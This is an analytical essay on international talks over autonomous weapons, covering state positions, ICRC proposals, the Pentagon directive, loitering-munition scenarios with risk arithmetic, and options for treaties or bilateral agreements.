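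Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It thinks the weapons could significantly reduce harm. It accepts that people should control them but wants each state to decide how. In its statement, the United States praised the agreed definition and asked for more work on how the existing rules apply. It proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they follow those rules, but it suggested no new prohibition.

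In September, China said little beyond supporting further rules within the convention and a new mandate that everyone could accept. Its 2022 working paper was more specific and proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. These would be lethal, act with no human control during their whole mission, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed what people expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover almost no weapons, and a working off switch would be enough to exempt one.

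India called the September text a strong and balanced foundation. It wanted more time for discussion, warned against stigmatising new technology, and said that countries "inhabit different security realities". KCLU lists Israel, the United States and Russia among the opponents of binding rules. At earlier sessions, Israeli delegates argued that autonomy could make attacks more precise.

One of the two additions the ICRC wants to the text is a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which closely follows the wording of the landmine ban. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not put civilians, or wounded or surrendering soldiers, at serious risk of an unlawful attack. Stop Killer Robots wants the same ban, and another on any weapon that people cannot meaningfully control.

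The ICRC would also restore the rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Its example of an object this would exclude is a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry troops. The bus is a lawful target while the soldiers are on board, but it may have gone back to carrying passengers by the time a weapon finds it.

As defenders of the existing law can point out, it already prohibits an attack on the bus full of passengers, and a careful commander would not send an autonomous weapon after buses. But the law doesn't specify how large an area the weapon may search, or for how long. Armies would set different limits, and Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches". The ICRC's limit would give them a common rule that a soldier could apply without a lawyer.

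### Defences that cannot wait

The US Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define what level is appropriate. It also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them.

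The directive exempts some defences from that review. To qualify, a defence must have an operator supervising it, attack objects and not people, and be meant to protect places such as bases and ships from attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers.

Delegation is easiest to defend in those cases. Suppose 100 attack drones approach a base at 50 metres a second and the base detects them three kilometres away. They will arrive in a minute. If every shot needs separate approval and five operators each take six seconds to approve one, they can approve 50 shots before the drones arrive. The other 50 drones would get through, and the army would lose the base.

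But a minute is enough for an officer to look at the whole formation, confirm that it is hostile and give one order to destroy it with the guns. Under in den Bosch's reading of a "specific group of targets", a person would then have chosen the targets, even though software aimed at each one. States could therefore require a human decision about an incoming swarm without requiring 100 separate decisions.

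A single missile that appears 15 seconds away leaves no time for that, so the crew still has to decide beforehand whether to switch on the automatic mode. But the argument from speed applies only to intercepting something that is already attacking, not to a drone searching a valley for parked trucks, where there is no such time pressure.

### One square kilometre for 20 minutes

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives and explodes. Suppose an officer sends one to search a square kilometre of farmland for 20 minutes and attack any vehicle it finds. The officer has studied the area all morning and seen only enemy trucks.

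The limits make the outcome easier to predict. If civilian vehicles turn up at random at an average rate of *r* per hour in each square kilometre, the chance that at least one appears in an area *A* during a time *T* is roughly:

**1 − exp(−*r A T*)**

With one civilian vehicle every two hours, the chance is about 15% if the munition searches the officer's square for 20 minutes. It rises to 81% if the munition searches ten square kilometres for the same 20 minutes, and to 95% if it searches the original square for six hours. A rule that limits only the area or only the time can therefore leave a high risk.

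None of these limits slows the attack. At minute 14, a vehicle drives into the square. The software classifies it in less than a second. The munition is a kilometre away, diving at 50 metres a second, and it hits the vehicle 20 seconds later, with no chance for the officer to judge the vehicle first.

The September text would probably allow the attack if the officer could anticipate and limit its effects. The ICRC's proposal would not allow it, since "any vehicle" includes buses, but would allow a search for tanks, which is much safer for civilians and just as fast.

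The officer may not have met every legal duty before launch. Sari (2026) divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding what the law says about that kind of target, and identifying the individual person or object. Because the duty concerns what the weapon actually attacks, Sari concludes that nobody can fully meet it when activating the weapon. If Sari is right, governments that rely on existing law already have a duty that continues after launch, though they could still argue that software may carry out part of it.

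### If someone had to approve the strike

A vehicle driving straight across the square at 40 kilometres an hour stays inside it for 90 seconds. If the munition must send a picture and wait for approval, sending the picture and getting the operator's attention takes perhaps ten of those seconds, and the dive takes another 20. That leaves the operator about a minute to look at the vehicle and decide.

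A weaker rule would let the munition attack at once but give the operator a chance to stop it during the dive.

| Rule | When a person judges | Time to judge this vehicle | If jamming cuts the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set at activation | Before launch | None | The attack goes ahead |
| A right to stop the attack | During the dive | About ten seconds | The attack goes ahead |
| A duty to approve each strike | After the munition finds the vehicle | About a minute, or several if the vehicle is parked | No attack |

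Only the duty to approve requires a person's decision before an attack. It also restricts armed forces the most, because an enemy with a good jammer could stop every strike by blocking the approval. A rule could still let a drone steer itself through jamming, as many in Ukraine do, provided the operator had approved the target before the signal failed.

The operator also has less than a minute per target when several arrive together. If a convoy of ten vehicles crosses the square and one operator handles all the munitions, each vehicle gets about six seconds. A duty to approve each strike therefore needs a limit on how many munitions one person may supervise. Without one, the operator will end up accepting all the software's suggestions.

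A limit on the number of attacks has received less attention than limits on time and area, but it could do more to restore decision time. Suppose software mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles. Fifty munitions over the same farmland could repeat that error 50 times within the permitted 20 minutes. If the munitions had to stop after five attacks until someone had looked at the results, the officer would have a chance to notice the error.

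The same limit could interrupt a flash war. If two opposing swarms could each make only five attacks per activation, they would stop after at most ten attacks in total, and people on both sides would have to decide whether to continue. Neither government could safely adopt this limit alone, because each would worry that the other's swarm would not stop.

Humanitarian law does little to reduce that danger. Two swarms that destroy only each other's drones may harm no civilians and break none of its rules, yet still start a war that neither government wanted. An instrument that only explained existing law would protect some people on the ground but do little to prevent such a war.

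### Other places to make a rule

Supporters of a treaty don't have to wait until 2028 to seek formal talks. Panama has suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, which allows a majority of the parties, if it includes at least 18, to call a conference on a new protocol. But the article also says that the conference must adopt a protocol in the same way as the original convention, which opponents would surely take to mean by consensus.

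The General Assembly does not require consensus. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade, and the Assembly adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also negotiate outside the UN, as the countries that wanted a landmine ban did in the 1990s.

States that moved the negotiations out of the convention would lose some allies. South Africa wants binding negotiations but warned against such a move at a meeting in September. South Korea and India also objected to splitting the discussion, and Russia called other forums counterproductive. France and Italy support binding rules, but both told the same meeting that they wanted the work to continue within the convention. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів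 в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on The Guardian's, lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol. Ukraine might hesitate to accept limits that did not bind Russia.

A treaty without the main military powers could still ban autonomous weapons that target people, and it could make companies and arms exporters in member countries reluctant to supply them. It would probably do more to protect civilians than to preserve time for human decisions. If the United States, China and Russia all stayed out, the treaty would not limit the swarms most likely to meet in a dangerous crisis.

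States agree to non-binding declarations much more readily than to binding agreements. In 2023 the United States launched a declaration on the military use of artificial intelligence, and more than 50 governments have endorsed it. They agreed, among other things, that armed forces should be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. Russia and China have not joined. Such a declaration might be enough for rivals who each prefer restraint as long as the other shows it (an assurance game), but not for rivals who each do better by abandoning restraint whatever the other does (a prisoner's dilemma).

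The United States and India both proposed in September that states compare how they apply the rules at home. The proposal is modest, but each side in a crisis would be less likely to misread the other's drones if it knew when they were allowed to fire.

An agreement among two or three powers could go further, because fewer governments would have to accept it and their weapons would be the ones that might confront each other. The 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on incidents at sea is a useful precedent. After years of collisions and near misses, the two sides agreed, without having to give up any weapons, that their ships would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other.

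A similar agreement today could keep armed uncrewed boats and aircraft at a distance from the other side's crewed ships in peacetime. If that distance were ten kilometres, a boat travelling at 80 kilometres an hour would take seven and a half minutes to cover it, and a drone travelling at 180 would take more than three. The ship's captain could use that time to call the other side or ask for orders.

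Deciding where the rule applies would be the hard part. China claims most of the South China Sea and regards Taiwan as its own territory. It might treat a promise to keep its drones away from American ships in these areas as an admission that the ships have a right to be there.
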